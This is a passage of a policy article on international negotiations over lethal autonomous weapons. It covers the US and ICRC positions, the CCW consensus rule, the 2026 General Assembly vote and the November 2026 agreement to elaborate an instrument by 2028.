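This standard is stricter than having a human in the loop. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in the loop but probably would not have met it. A sailor supervising a Phalanx gun might meet it without approving any shots, because he knows what the gun will fire at.

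Campaigners want human control over each attack, but it is unclear how much one attack includes. Suppose an officer sends a drone to hunt tanks for two hours. His decision at launch may be enough if the whole flight is one attack, but if each tank is a separate attack, somebody has to make a decision every time the drone finds one.

American officials prefer the Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a paper for the Geneva talks in August 2018, they pointed out that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still use hardly any judgment, approving its suggestions by reflex. They cared more about whether the weapon does what its commander intends, which automation can sometimes help with.

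This is a reasonable point, but Article 36 was thinking of the same button-pressing operator when it chose the word "meaningful". The two phrases differ more on what happens after launch, because a rule requiring "control" would cast doubt on missiles the United States already has and cannot call back.

Diplomats have since combined the two terms. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by the chair of the talks. The phrase includes each side's preferred word, and "context-appropriate" lets them disagree about how much judgement or control a weapon needs.

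### The American case against a treaty

American delegations argue that the existing law of war is enough, because it already forbids commanders to use an autonomous weapon unless they can do so lawfully. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles based on this view. The articles would have prohibited autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians and those whose effects nobody could limit as the law requires, both of which the law already forbids.

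The Americans also argue that autonomy can protect civilians. Their March 2018 paper gave the example of munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves so that they do not kill a passer-by later. It also listed software that shows commanders where civilians are, weapons that home in on a target instead of shelling the area around it, and robots that give soldiers less reason to fire quickly in self-defence. Human Rights Watch's *Support Grows for Killer Robots Ban* (2018) called it alarming that the United States and four other countries wanted to explore such "benefits". The benefits are plausible, but most do not require a machine to select people as targets, so a treaty could leave the technologies behind them legal.

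American officials prefer voluntary standards. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* quotes their delegation as saying in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law requires and encourage responsible behaviour. Their proposal to spend two years working on a code of conduct received little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

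In February 2023 the State Department published its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. The endorsing countries pledge to test their systems, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also pledge to train users to understand a system's limits and to guard against automation bias.

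The declaration's one advantage over the treaty proposals is that it covers software that advises commanders, such as Maven, as well as weapons. But it is not legally binding. The United States had promised this training three years before the Minab attack, yet some Central Command staff still misunderstood Maven. A treaty might not have improved their training either, but it would have given other governments a legal basis for complaint.

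### The Red Cross's case for one

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, thinks general rules are not enough. It argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons probably "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". Without knowing this, they can hardly judge whether an attack is proportionate. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, adds in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after somebody activates the weapon, which may not recognise the change.

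The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by limiting, for example, where and for how long they operate. Gisel considers the risk from ships' missile defences relatively limited and is more worried about munitions that search for enemy radars.

The table applies this proposal to the three hypothetical weapons used earlier to explain the Pentagon's directive.

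| Weapon | Pentagon rules of 2023 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that shoots down rockets over a base | No senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Drone that searches an area for one model of tank | Senior review | Allowed within tight limits, if predictable |
| Robot that shoots people it identifies as attackers | Senior review | Banned |

The Pentagon and the ICRC disagree most about robots that decide whom to kill. The ICRC objects to them however well they perform, because letting an algorithm decide who dies crosses what Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, calls "a moral red line" in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). American officials want to be able to judge each such weapon on its performance and planned use.

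### How one country can stop the rest

Governments have held these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol or hold up a meeting by objecting to its agenda.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, which encourages governments to settle for whatever the most reluctant one will accept. The rule is meant to keep the countries with the most advanced weapons in the treaty, since restrictions do little good if those countries stay outside them. The parties have not restricted a new kind of weapon since the 1990s.

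The parties held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In August 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". VOA's *Group* (2018) reports that one was that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles were not binding and concerned responsibility more than control. The group's Indian chair, Amandeep Gill, warned against attributing human qualities to the weapons and said they were not like "Iron Man and Terminator".

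At the review conference of December 2021, most countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022.

In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more specific task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This let opponents of a treaty help with the wording without accepting that it would become law. By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed to describe lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The Pentagon's definition does not include "identify", so a government might argue that a weapon falls outside the Geneva text if people have already identified the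 target.

The experts adopted a full set of elements by consensus in September 2026. Agreement required compromises, according to an article by the German site heise, carried in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. The text had no provisions on whether a weapon is predictable, reliable or traceable, and it did not cover AI used to select targets, such as the AI Israel's army has used in Gaza. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites an earlier report that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI. Such a check might have helped in Minab. The claim about the amendments is second-hand, but it fits heise's description.

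### The vote in New York

The General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

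The committee had passed its first resolution on the subject in November 2023 by an almost identical margin, 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to report on governments' views, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023), and the United States voted for it. The later one called for negotiations, and the United States voted against it.

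These resolutions are not binding, and not all 163 supporters pressed for a treaty in Geneva three weeks later. The campaign counted more than 95 countries that did, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Some of the others were not parties to the CCW, and their votes in New York committed them to very little.

### The conference of November 2026

The review conference opened on 16 November with two incompatible proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty and finish within a year. The United States proposed spending five years discussing non-binding guidelines, NPR reported.

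Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. It wanted observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, to speak only at the end, but no other country supported this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia wanted to prevent the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine. Delegates spent much of the week in closed informal talks and never carried out the five-yearly review of the existing protocols.

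A draft seen by the news agency AFP proposed negotiating a protocol that would mainly set out how existing law applies to these weapons. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). On 21 November, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). "Negotiate" normally implies a treaty, but an instrument that countries "elaborate" could also be a code of conduct or a handbook.

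Two years is closer to the one year that treaty supporters wanted than to the five the United States wanted. Neither side got its way on legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC called the mandate a missed opportunity.

### Who stood in the way?

Accounts of the conference agree that Russia did most to obstruct it, but differ on whether other countries were also responsible. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia (HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*).

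Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had acted in bad faith while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. A Reuters report, published by Cyprus Mail as *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), lists the United States and Israel with Russia as opponents of binding rules. A Swissinfo extract in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a ban.

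These accounts are compatible if the United States opposed a treaty but did not try to wreck the meeting. Its five-year proposal and its October vote leave little doubt that it opposed a treaty. But under the consensus rule, a government can stay quiet while another objects, so nobody can tell whether the United States would have blocked a stronger text if Russia had accepted it.

Reports also disagree about the position of American allies. Antena 3 lists France and Germany among the countries against a binding law, whereas IBTimes UK includes them among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one. The German foreign ministry told heise that it was willing to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out supporting something else, which may explain why reporters put Germany on both sides. China's position is less clear. Antena 3 reports that China expressed support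 for a new protocol or openness to one, but it had abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted by Excélsior, thinks China is being deliberately ambiguous, since it favours a binding instrument only "when conditions have matured".

### What could happen by 2028

The expert group is to work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether its text should become a binding protocol. The parties would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block it. It would bind only the countries that ratified it. The United States could therefore allow a protocol and stay out, but it would probably face pressure from allies that had joined, particularly when their forces fought together.

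Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, either through the General Assembly or on their own, as governments did for the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told The Guardian that countries can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty could require meaningful human control without American or Russian consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.
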